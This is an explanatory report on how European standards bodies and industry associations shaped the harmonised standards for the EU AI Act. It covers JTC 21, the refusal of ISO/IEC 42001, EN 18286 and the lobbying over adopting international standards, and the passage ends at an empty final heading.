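# European industry and national standards bodies on the AI Act's harmonised standards

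## How the AI Act relies on European standards, and who writes them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. For high-risk systems, the Act mostly specifies required results rather than methods. For example, a provider (the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name) must run a risk management system, but *Bridging legislation and innovation*, by Amirifar and Collot, points out that the law defines neither the scope of that risk management system nor its methods. Technical standards, written by committees outside the EU institutions, are meant to supply these details.

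European companies and standards bodies have argued over whether the committees drafting the AI Act's standards should adopt existing international ones or write new ones for Europe. When the standards ran late, industry also argued that the law should be delayed until they were ready. Both arguments depend on a procedure that few people outside the field know.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and a system intended for one of them is generally high-risk. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, covering goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside body's assessment. Annex III systems now have to meet the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027, and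 Annex I systems eight months later, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's researchers last updated in October 2026.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

In 1985, the EU began limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission describes this history in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The system centres on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws.

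The request comes first. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for it. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. The request names ten subjects, which the European Commission lists in its public questions and answers on AI standards:

- risk management
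- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one that matched the final text of the Act. The new deadline was August 2026, according to slides from the drafting committee's secretariat to national governments, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The first high-risk rules were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had no time to prepare even if the standards had been delivered on time.

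JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Its members argue over single verbs, with some reason, because a change of verb changes what a company has to do. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials attend the meetings but do not vote or draft. They explain the law to the experts and try to catch faults that would later make the Commission reject the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all the drafts that existed at the time and commented on them.

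National standards bodies each run a public enquiry on the finished draft in their own country. DIN, for example, sells the draft on quality management in a German edition, and the Slovenian body issued it under a Slovenian number. Anyone may comment. The national bodies then ordinarily vote twice, once at the enquiry and again in a formal vote on the corrected text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that urgent AI Act standards could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, which summarises their notice.

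The Commission then assesses the adopted text. For the AI Act it relies on its AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, though in many other fields it has used outside consultants. The officials check whether the standard gives the level of protection the law requires and whether it fulfils the request. They are not allowed to rewrite the technical content. If they are satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

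A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally to a standard after the Commission has cited it. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

This last stage has become stricter over the past decade. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission then tightened its checks and moved the references to these standards from the Official Journal's notices series to its legislation series. Texts written by engineering committees now get something close to a legal review, and may fail it because of wording that the engineers found acceptable.

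### What a cited standard does for a company

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under Annex III, so a firm that sells it must meet the Act's requirements on data, logging, human oversight and other matters. If the firm follows a harmonised standard, it gains the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. In the 2025 request, the European Commission repeats the Act's condition that the presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof".

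Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a firm may ignore them. It must then show by its own means that it meets the law, which Bisconti and Galisai describe as defending a private method line by line before an assessor who has nothing to compare it with. A large company with a legal department may be able to tolerate this, but a small one will probably want the standard, so a missing standard is a burden even though nobody is obliged to use it.

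A firm can check how far the presumption of conformity reaches in an annex at the back of the standard, known as Annex Z (labelled ZA or ZZ in practice). The annex is a table that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law. One row might match a clause on retaining logs with the Act's article on record keeping. If the table has no entry for a legal requirement, following the standard gives no presumption for that requirement. Bisconti and Galisai want the mapping to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague table weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

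Annex Z also explains much of the difficulty with international standards. A committee writing for the whole world has no reason to arrange its clauses around one jurisdiction's statute, so someone in Europe has to map the clauses to the statute afterwards, and may find that they do not match.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal. Following these rules gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. Unlike with a standard, a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

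### Who votes and who lobbies

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, and only they vote on a European standard. DIN, the German Institute for Standardisation, represents Germany in CEN and in ISO, the worldwide organisation for general standards. DKE, its electrotechnical counterpart, represents it in CENELEC and in IEC, ISO's sister organisation for electrical technology. AFNOR is the French standards body. Like DIN, it is a private association with a public mandate.

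Each national body forms its position in committees that mirror the European ones. For example, DIN (2026) assigns the quality management draft to a German working committee on "Foundational standards and conformity", the counterpart of JTC 21's second working group. A firm that wants a say in a European standard sends an employee to the national committee, which may then send that person to JTC 21. Company experts therefore help decide how a country such as Germany or France casts its vote.

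Three trade associations also try to shape the outcome, without a vote:

- DIGITALEUROPE, based in Brussels, speaks for technology companies and for national digital associations.
- BusinessEurope is the confederation of Europe's national business federations.
- Bitkom is the association of Germany's digital industry and a member of DIGITALEUROPE, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it may look.

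Industry associations publish position papers and lobby the Commission, while their member companies supply experts to the committees. Other interest groups can comment on drafts if they have partner or liaison status in JTC 21. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations with that status, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC.

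It is hard to tell how the seats are divided between industry and other groups. The JTC 21 secretariat says participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and non-governmental organisations, but it gives no breakdown. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the work. When it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied in August 2025 that they held no documents showing them. The group complained to the Ombudsman, whose office opened the inquiry mentioned above. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

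### Taking over an international text or writing a European one

ISO and IEC share an AI committee, SC 42, which began before JTC 21 and has published far more. A European committee that needs a standard can therefore often start from an international one. The Vienna agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt agreement between CENELEC and IEC govern how this works. Under either agreement, one side can lead the drafting while experts from the other take part. Both sides then vote on the text in parallel, and if both approve, it becomes an international and a European standard at the same time. CENELEC can also offer a new project to IEC first and adopt the result.

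A European standard adopted from an international one can be identical to it or differ from it in important ways. HLF Workstream 4's *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025) describes the usual process, using IEC as an example. The European committee reviews the international draft, an assessor checks it against EU law, and IEC receives the assessor's comments. If the international committee accepts them, the text needs little more than an Annex Z. If it declines, perhaps because members outside Europe have no use for the change, the Europeans add "common modifications", which change the text only for Europe.

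The alternative is a Europe-specific standard, which JTC 21 drafts itself. Both critics and supporters often call such texts "homegrown". They can still refer to international standards or reuse portions of them, and ISO or IEC may later take them up. Position papers tend not to mention the many intermediate cases between an unmodified ISO text and one written from scratch.

Official policy favours international standards. Under its terms of reference, JTC 21 is to consider adopting SC 42's work, and the Commission says that European standardisation relies "preferably on international standards". The Commission makes an exception for international standards that do not align with the AI Act, and cites ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as an example.

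Workstream 4 of the High-Level Forum, which advises the Commission on standardisation, also compared adopting international standards with writing European ones. Its members included DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope, trade unions, consumer groups and several governments, among them Germany's. They gave high importance to two advantages of international standards, which are that firms save money by selling one product design worldwide and that world trade rules favour such standards. They gave equally high importance to the risk that international committees, which include societal groups differently, would reflect European values less. Their ratings for European standards were the reverse. The advantages were more European influence and a closer fit with EU policy, and the drawback was higher costs for firms that must then follow different standards in different markets.

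The experts listed the formal demands of a Commission request as a drawback of both homegrown standards and adopted international ones, again with a high rating. They found it constraining, for example, to have to separate clauses that serve the law from clauses that do not. If they are right, adopting international standards would leave in place part of the burden that industry attributes to homegrown ones. The group also hoped to measure how far European and international standards diverge in practice, using machinery, a much older field than AI, as its test case. It could not obtain conclusive data, so claims about the cost of divergence in AI have little measurement behind them.

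### The state of the work in late 2026

The latest available count, from Luxembourg's standards authorities, is in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In July 2026, JTC 21 had 18 published documents and 35 in development, while SC 42 had 44 published and 48 in development.

| Committee | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (European) | 18 | 35 |
| SC 42 (international) | 44 | 48 |

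These totals are a poor guide to readiness for the AI Act. Of the five published JTC 21 documents highlighted in the Luxembourg sheet, three are technical reports, which set no requirements, and a fourth covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. Some of the unfinished work, such as a standard on environmental impact, is also outside the ten subjects of the Commission's request.

Only the fifth document, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the whole process by late October. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October. That was almost three and a half years after the first request.

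Parliament's researchers found on 21 October that every other standard for the Act was still in development. The July sheet lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment only as drafts. The firm with the recruitment software can now follow a cited standard in organising its quality management, but it has none for its training data or for the oversight that a human recruiter must be able to exercise.

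## The German and French standards bodies and the refusal of ISO/IEC 42001

DIN and DKE were planning AI standards before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In November 2020 they published a national roadmap for AI standardisation, which Germany's economics ministry had commissioned. The second edition, DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed in December 2022. More than 570 people from industry, research, government and civil society worked on it, and it makes six main recommendations:

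- a general programme for assessing and certifying trustworthy AI systems
- data infrastructure, and standards for the quality of data
- attention to people as part of the system at every stage of its life
- methods for assessing medical AI that goes on learning in use
- best practices and assurance for AI in transport
- common data standards and modelling techniques for efficient, sustainable AI

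The roadmap's summary also lists "more than 116 identified standardization needs", but many of these are not work for standards committees. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), a progress brochure, counts 122 needs for action and assigns only 85 to standardisation. The 122 include the six main recommendations, which probably explains the gap between the two totals. The companion brochure on the 2020 roadmap, DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), sorts that roadmap's 83 needs the same way.

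| Needs for action | 2020 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| For standards committees | 46 | 85 |
| For researchers | 10 | 18 |
| For lawmakers | 11 | 9 |
| General notes | 11 | 4 |
| Main recommendations | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 83 | 122 |

DIN and DKE wanted work to start at national level and "especially at European and international level", without presenting the last two as alternatives. Robert Habeck, then economics minister, wrote in the roadmap's preface that European standards would supply the AI Act's technical detail, while international ones would define the world market in which German firms sell. He wanted Germany to be active in the international committees so that European values would count there too.

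In practice DIN relied mostly on international texts to carry out the six recommendations. Of the 15 documents it listed for this in April 2024, counting a series as one, eleven came from ISO, alone or with IEC, three were German and one came from JTC 21. Under the first recommendation, on certification, DIN listed ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Germany's plans for certifying AI therefore depended partly on ISO/IEC 42001, which the EU was about to turn down for the AI Act.

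### The early "no"

ISO/IEC 42001, published at the end of 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets out how an organisation should make policies for AI, assign responsibilities, check its own work and improve it. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and by mid-2024 consultants and auditors in many countries were selling related services. The standard was an obvious candidate for adoption because quality management is one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request.

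At a webinar on 17 July 2024, the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, explained why this did not happen (the slides are DIN and DKE's *Europäische KI-Normung*, 2024). Hallensleben worked for VDE, the German electrical engineering association, which supports DKE jointly with DIN. He called adoption the preferred route, mainly because European committees have limited capacity. But he said JTC 21 should adopt an international text only when it was finished or nearly finished, since delays in ISO would otherwise delay the European work.

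The EU gave ISO/IEC 42001 what Hallensleben called an early "no", even though the standard was finished. Smith reports that the Commission's AI Office described the standard in May 2024 as not fully aligned with the final Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the similar reason that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires.

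Hallensleben listed three mismatches. To illustrate them, suppose a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sells software that screens CVs. The software processes 50,000 applicants a year, including 5,000 who have taken a career break to raise children, and it wrongly rejects one in ten of those 5,000.

The first mismatch is over the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act needs the product-safety definition, which Hallensleben's slide gives as harm multiplied by its probability. If the company's objectives are to keep its customers and stay out of court, and only two or three of the 500 wrongly rejected people ever complain, the risk to those objectives is small. For an applicant with a career break, however, the probability of wrongful rejection is 10%,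 and the harm is the loss of a fair chance at a job. A conscientious company could make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but under the product-safety definition it has to consider the harm to them whatever its objectives are.

Second, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while the Act applies to a product. The certificate shows that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not that the current version of the CV software is fit for sale. The Act's quality management duty also falls on the organisation, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks on the slide, but the Act imposes that duty to make particular systems comply with the law.

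The third mismatch is between good practice and requirements that an authority can measure and enforce. An auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for testing its software for bias and follows it, but an authority that wants the software off the market needs a requirement that the software itself can fail to meet.

But such requirements were not ready elsewhere. At the same webinar, Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, the German body that accredits testers and certifiers, said there were hardly any scientifically sound test methods for AI models. Testers also lacked metrics and good reference data. After rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 as too soft, JTC 21 therefore had to write firmer requirements with little existing work to build on.

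### Where international texts fall short

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, examined the same problem for all ten subjects of the request. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC brief, sets out what standards for the Act should look like. It gives its seven authors' views, not the Commission's official position. Its main objection, which matches Hallensleben's first two points, is that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

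They had other reasons too. Many modern systems, including those built on generative AI, fell outside the international standards that existed at the time, and a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. But they warned that a long list of abstract requirements would be highly counterproductive, and they did not expect a standard to fix accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. A standard could meet the demand for "measurable requirements" by specifying how a provider must choose its metrics and thresholds and what evidence it must keep.

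The JRC's verdict on ISO and IEC also varied a good deal by subject:

| Subject | What existing international work offered in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Very different aims and definitions |
| Data | Gaps, especially in linking data measures to the risks of a particular system |
| Transparency | Possibly a solid foundation, in a taxonomy then close to publication |
| Robustness | Techniques for some types of system |
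| Cybersecurity | Controls for the underlying IT, but little on attacks specific to AI |
| Quality management | Some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Conformity assessment | General principles and guidance |

This favours deciding subject by subject over adopting everything or nothing. The fit was weakest in risk management. Under the Act, a provider should choose its data, oversight and testing according to the risks it has identified, so a standard with the wrong concept of risk would cause problems in those areas too.

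ISO/IEC 42001 was unlikely to fit the AI Act well because ISO and IEC finished the standard about half a year before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. Its drafters could follow the negotiations in Brussels, but they did not have a final text to work from.

### What JTC 21 wrote instead

Hallensleben described the committee's solution as Europe-specific standards for quality and risk management that would refer heavily to ISO/IEC 42001 and other ISO texts. The first of these is EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026.

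The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), unusually defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It calls for the provider to identify the rules that apply to it and adopt a strategy for meeting them. It covers an AI system from conception and design through testing and sale to monitoring in use, including the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights.

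The draft also deals with the dispute about risk. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, which is close to the ISO 31000 approach. Another, in the chapter on making the product, covers risks the provider has to address there, and the introduction names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The CV company would have to deal with both kinds of risk, so it could no longer treat the 500 rejected applicants as a minor matter just because few of them complain.

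EN 18286 still draws a good deal on ISO standards. In 2024 the German committee expected it to use material from ISO/IEC 42001 and from ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. One annex of the draft matches its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and another matches them to ISO/IEC 42001. Smith adds that the draft contains notes for organisations that already use ISO/IEC 42001. The published text also explains these correspondences, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's page on its national edition. A provider does not need a separate system for the AI Act. A maker of medical devices, for instance, can build the new requirements into its existing ISO 13485 processes.

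The CV company can therefore probably reuse part of its work on ISO/IEC 42001, such as its assignment of roles, staff training and internal reviews. But its certificate gives it no presumption of conformity, and the company still has to check its procedures against the parts of EN 18286 that come directly from the Act, such as the compliance strategy and incident reporting.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promises companies a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The standard does less to fix the third mismatch, because it mostly governs how a provider works. It leaves matters such as bias and accuracy to the unfinished standards, so an authority still has no cited standard for judging the CV software's error rates.

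Europe still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. JTC 21's second working group, which also handled quality management, put the text out to enquiry in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), dates the resulting standard to 18 March 2026. The EU's refusal therefore seems to have concerned only the legal effect that comes with a harmonised standard. BSI presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for good governance across an organisation that complements EN 18286, which is for high-risk systems under the Act.

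The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. In July 2024 the German committee expected it to largely follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. If the final text does, JTC 21 will have replaced one ISO model with another, taken from a field where risk already means harm to people.

Medical devices are an imperfect model, however. Engineers can often estimate how likely a device is to injure a patient and how badly, but the severity of discrimination against a job applicant is harder to grade. The JRC paper recommended product safety standards as a reference, but said the AI standard would need new elements to cover fundamental rights and the way software changes over its life.

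### France's part in the work

France led two of JTC 21's five working groups in 2024. One was a strategic advisory group that writes no standards. The other, on foundational and societal aspects, was drafting a "trustworthiness framework" that was meant at the time to touch on all the Act's requirements. The framework now has three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Luxembourg, not France, led the group on quality and risk management, which did the work that replaced ISO/IEC 42001.

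AFNOR's view of the refusal is unclear. While ISO/IEC 42001 was still in development, ActuIA, a French site on AI, described a six-part standardisation roadmap, apparently AFNOR's. The roadmap pointed to ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management systems that companies would need, and to ISO/IEC 23894 for their risk management systems. The Commission later refused ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and AFNOR may have changed its mind since the roadmap.

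The *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) is no more decisive. In it, the French state promises to support investment in standards work, partly through a research tax credit, and wants future standards to reflect "nos valeurs" (our values). France could pursue that aim by writing European standards or by gaining influence in ISO.

### Germany's committee and its case for working through ISO

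A joint DIN and DKE committee on AI decides the German position. In 2024 its chair was Peter Deussen, who worked for Microsoft Germany. The committee had organised its working groups to match those of the international AI committee, SC 42, and assigned JTC 21's projects to them case by case.

At the July 2024 webinar, Deussen appealed for companies from more industries to take part. He said that civil society organisations, universities, the IT sector, consultancies and medical device makers dominated the discussion. He argued that without a wider range of industries, the standards would not be acceptable to everyone or affordable to apply. His account seems to conflict with Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that a few large companies dominate, but neither side gave a count of members. Deussen's post also does not show that Microsoft steered Germany's votes.

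Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, the German convenor of the cybersecurity group, complained at the webinar that too few experts, and too few Germans in particular, were writing text. She warned that a consensus in JTC 21 could clash with existing standards or with the interests of European industry. DIN had recruited 247 AI specialists while carrying out the second roadmap, but only 63 joined standards committees, and the others joined looser groups, such as user circles.

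DIN and DKE set out their broader position in DIN's *Digitale Souveränität sichern* (2026), a digital sovereignty paper from a strategy group that advises both bodies. They want Europe to represent its interests in ISO and IEC early, especially on sensitive subjects such as AI, and ask governments to help pay for experts and their travel. They argue that if the world adopts standards that Europeans have shaped, European firms gain easier access to foreign markets and European values spread with the technology. They also ask lawmakers to design laws such as the AI Act to be compatible with international standards, instead of creating "geschlossene Normwelten" (closed worlds of standards).

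To make ISO/IEC 42001 fit the AI Act, either the EU would have had to give up a definition of risk on which its product safety law relies, or ISO and IEC would have had to depart from the one their management standards share. Earlier European influence might have produced a text that was easier to modify, but countries outside Europe had little reason to accept the Act's categories. DIN and DKE want to strengthen Europe's capacity to write its own standards. Bitkom has objected more directly to Europe-specific standards.

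## DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope and Bitkom on using international standards

All three trade associations want European standards to follow international ones. Only Bitkom has said which ISO texts the AI Act's standards should build on, so its proposals are the easiest to test.

### Bitkom's alternatives to "homegrown" standards

Bitkom's *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) calls for "clear priority to the adoption of existing ISO standards for AI". Bitkom expected this to speed up the work and help European firms sell abroad. It also wanted more general standards, because medicine, carmaking and IT tolerate different faults and manage risk differently.

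The association became more specific in May 2025. In Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards"), it complained that over-detailed, "homegrown European standards" undermine international compatibility and could prove unworkable. Besides more time, it asked for:

- quality management built on ISO 9001, the general standard, or on ISO/IEC 42001 for AI
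- risk management built on ISO 31000, or on ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI
- conformity assessment based entirely on the documents of CASCO, the ISO committee that writes rules for testers, inspectors and certifiers
- fewer and simpler projects, limited to what the Act strictly requires

For quality management, Bitkom cites a 2023 ISO survey in which 1.25 million organisations worldwide held ISO 9001 certificates. The paper does not state the argument, but the implied reasoning is that these organisations already control their documents, train their staff and undergo audits. If the AI Act standard builds on ISO 9001, a certified provider can add the missing parts to the system it already runs, whereas a standard with a different structure may leave it running two systems. The figure is a poor guide to the size of this benefit because it covers every industry in every country,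 and most of those organisations probably do not sell high-risk AI in the EU.

The objection that ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations, not products, also applies to ISO 9001. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS describes ISO 9001 as a standard for meeting customer and regulatory needs. The CV software company's customers are employers. An employer who gets a good shortlist has no reason to complain about the 500 applicants the software wrongly rejected, so the company could keep its customers happy without finding the fault.

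Bitkom wanted JTC 21 to write technical requirements that firms could meet within their existing management systems, instead of inventing a separate kind of quality or risk management for AI. It did not propose that an ISO 9001 certificate should be enough. Other standards would set the requirements on bias and accuracy, and firms would use ISO 9001 only to organise the work.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, came fairly close in practice to what Bitkom wanted. It is specific to AI, which Bitkom opposed, but CMS concluded from the draft's annexes on the two ISO standards that "most organisations can adapt rather than rebuild".

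Bitkom's answer works less well for risk management, where the main obstacle is ISO 31000's definition of risk. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also contain only guidance, so JTC 21 would have had to change the definition and turn the recommendations into requirements, which might have left little of the original standards. Bitkom also suggested building on sector standards, such as those for medical devices and machinery, which is much closer to what the German committee expected JTC 21 to do.

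There is less disagreement about conformity assessment. The JRC researchers also saw the CASCO documents as a basis for the new standard, but they considered them generic and wanted JTC 21 to specify how to assess an AI system against the Act. They also wanted competence criteria for assessors, including a provider's own staff in a self-assessment. Bitkom's word "vollständig" (entirely) seems to allow few such additions.

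Bitkom's request for fewer projects had no visible effect. The JRC brief mentions 37 standardisation activities in 2024, and the Luxembourg count for July 2026 lists 53 published documents and drafts, although the two may not cover the same things. The request is also in tension with Bitkom's preference for adopting international standards. The 37 activities included adopted international standards, but the JRC researchers expected most of the requirements to be in a smaller set of documents, most of them developed in Europe. If JTC 21 had kept only what the Act strictly requires, it might have dropped some of the international texts first.

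The complaint about excessive detail is harder to judge without the finished standards. The JRC researchers thought that clear, precise requirements would make compliance easier, especially for small firms, while Bitkom feared that they would clash with established practice in each industry, and both can be right about different clauses. Bitkom's *Practical Proposals for European ICT Standardisation* (2025) gives an example from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Act requires manufacturers to list at least the top-level software components on which a product depends. Bitkom says the standard requires them to try to list all components, and calls this "industry-driven" gold-plating. Bitkom therefore attributes the excess to industry, and companies' experts could add similar requirements in an ISO committee.

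### DIGITALEUROPE's two papers of 2025

In August 2019, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) argued in its recommendations on AI standards that companies need global scale to compete and that global standards support this better than regional ones. It called standards "not an appropriate tool for codifying cultural norms or values" and said they should be adaptable to many value systems, though it wanted international committees to consider the EU's policy objectives. By contrast, DIN, DKE and the French government hope to spread European values through standards, and the AI Act relies on standards to help protect fundamental rights.

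DIGITALEUROPE returned to the subject on 20 May 2025 in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence*, a paper on the planned review of the EU's Standardisation Regulation, which governs European standardisation. The paper states that most regulatory needs, even in AI, "can be met using existing international standards", and that Europe should adopt these fully. It argues that European adaptations often require extra specifications, which take time, raise costs and create barriers to trade. But it does not name any AI standard or match one to an article of the Act.

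DIGITALEUROPE also defines international standards broadly, including specifications from the engineers' association IEEE and the web standards body W3C if they meet the law's essential requirements and World Trade Organization principles. It wants a fast track for adopting them. It also proposes letting companies use parts of a standard for compliance as the committees finish them.

In the same paper, DIGITALEUROPE blames the Commission's assessment for much of the delay in European standards. Until mid-2022, the consultants who check standards for the Commission positively assessed only about 19 per cent of those submitted, across all sectors. DIGITALEUROPE attributes much of this to unclear legal expectations, particularly about Annex Z. It estimates that an expert drafting the annex for a medical device standard must first read more than 300 pages, which takes 37 to 40 hours. It proposes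 trained Annex Z advisers and earlier involvement of the assessors.

A negative assessment is often not final. BusinessEurope (2025) quotes a similarly high rate of negative assessments, 68.7 per cent between 2018 and 2022, but also reports that the Commission cited 3,272 of the 4,942 standards offered to it between 2013 and 2024, or about 66 per cent. The periods differ, but committees probably corrected many of the rejected texts.

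The assessment problem is also a weak argument for international standards, because an adopted ISO text needs an Annex Z and has to pass the same check. It is unclear whether the problem is as bad for AI, where the Commission relies on its own AI Office and the JRC. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months, compared with the average of around a year that BusinessEurope gives, but it is the only AI Act standard to have completed this stage so far.

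On 4 June 2025, fifteen days after the first paper, DIGITALEUROPE published its recommendations for simplifying the AI Act. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025) states that existing international standards "cannot simply be reused or slightly adapted" because the Act has "European-specific regulatory priorities", and that committees therefore often have to write new standards from scratch. DIGITALEUROPE used this point to argue for a longer timetable.

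The May paper is about reforming the system, so it may describe what EU law should accept, while the June paper is about a law already in force and may describe what the AI Act does accept. If so, DIGITALEUROPE thinks ISO standards would give enough protection, but accepts that JTC 21 must write different standards as long as the Act requires them.

But DIGITALEUROPE's June paper proposes many amendments to the Act, such as abolishing the registration of AI systems and denying authorities access to source code. None of them would bring the requirements on risk management or data closer to ISO's approach, although the paper was the place to ask for such changes if DIGITALEUROPE thought the requirements were needlessly European.

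Another way to reconcile the papers is to stress the word "most". International standards might cover many needs, such as the security of the underlying IT, while Europe writes the core requirements itself. This reading is close to what the JRC found, but much weaker than the May paper's call for full adoption. The June statement has better support because it deals with the AI Act specifically and gives a reason that matches the JRC's findings. It also puts DIGITALEUROPE at odds with its member Bitkom, which had just criticised JTC 21 for writing homegrown standards.

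### BusinessEurope's general case for alignment

BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (July 2025) lists 29 problems with EU digital law. Several concern the AI Act, including its deadlines and the Commission's template for monitoring AI systems after sale, but the paper does not argue for adopting ISO or IEC standards.

Under some product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can avoid an assessment by an outside body. AI in such products is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so BusinessEurope argues that following the standards should also keep the AI out of the high-risk category. It says the Commission disagrees in the case of radio equipment.

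In its December 2025 response to the consultation on the Standardisation Regulation, BusinessEurope said it wants to uphold "the primacy of international standards" and avoid any decoupling "at all costs". It adds in its questionnaire answers, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision* (2025), that existing global standards "should always be given priority" when harmonised ones are late or missing.

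Its main reason is that experts are scarce, and if European and international standards are aligned, they can work on one text instead of two. Each country has one vote on international standards, which gives Europe's many national bodies considerable weight. BusinessEurope cites an older estimate that companies finance 93 to 95 per cent of standardisation and that one standard costs about €1 million. These are sensible reasons to start with an international text where one fits, but they do not show that the existing AI standards fit the Act.

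BusinessEurope uses lighting as an example of the problems divergence causes. In 2022 Saudi Arabia began to require the 2020 version of an IEC standard, but the EU did not approve its own version until 2023. The gap disrupted manufacturers' certification, product launches and marketing. However, the EU was already using an older version of the international standard, so adopting international standards does not prevent divergence if Europe is slow to update them.

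BusinessEurope's one direct criticism of the AI Act is that standards committees have ended up making legislative decisions. For example, the Act does not say how much more often the CV software may wrongly reject applicants with career breaks than other applicants, so the people writing the standard must either choose a limit or leave the choice to the provider. An ISO committee would be no better placed to decide this for the EU. BusinessEurope proposes checking the quality of the Commission's requests before they go to the standards bodies, which could help whichever kind of standard the committees then use.

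### Private consortia and copyright

The associations differ over specifications from bodies such as IEEE and W3C. DIGITALEUROPE wants a fast track for them. Bitkom would accept them only after European committees have examined them and reached a consensus. BusinessEurope sees their appeal but doubts that many such bodies can match the broad participation of the European organisations. It fears that the Commission would put standardisation requests out to tender and get weaker standards.

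The three associations agree more closely about copyright. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice required public access to harmonised standards. ISO, IEC and the national bodies sell their standards, so they could lose income when Europe turns an international text into a harmonised standard. BusinessEurope says the judgment has jeopardised Europe's relationship with the international organisations. All three want some form of compensation for the copyright holders. Without it, ISO and IEC may become less willing to let Europe use their texts, even texts that fit the law well.

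### Whose interests the associations represent

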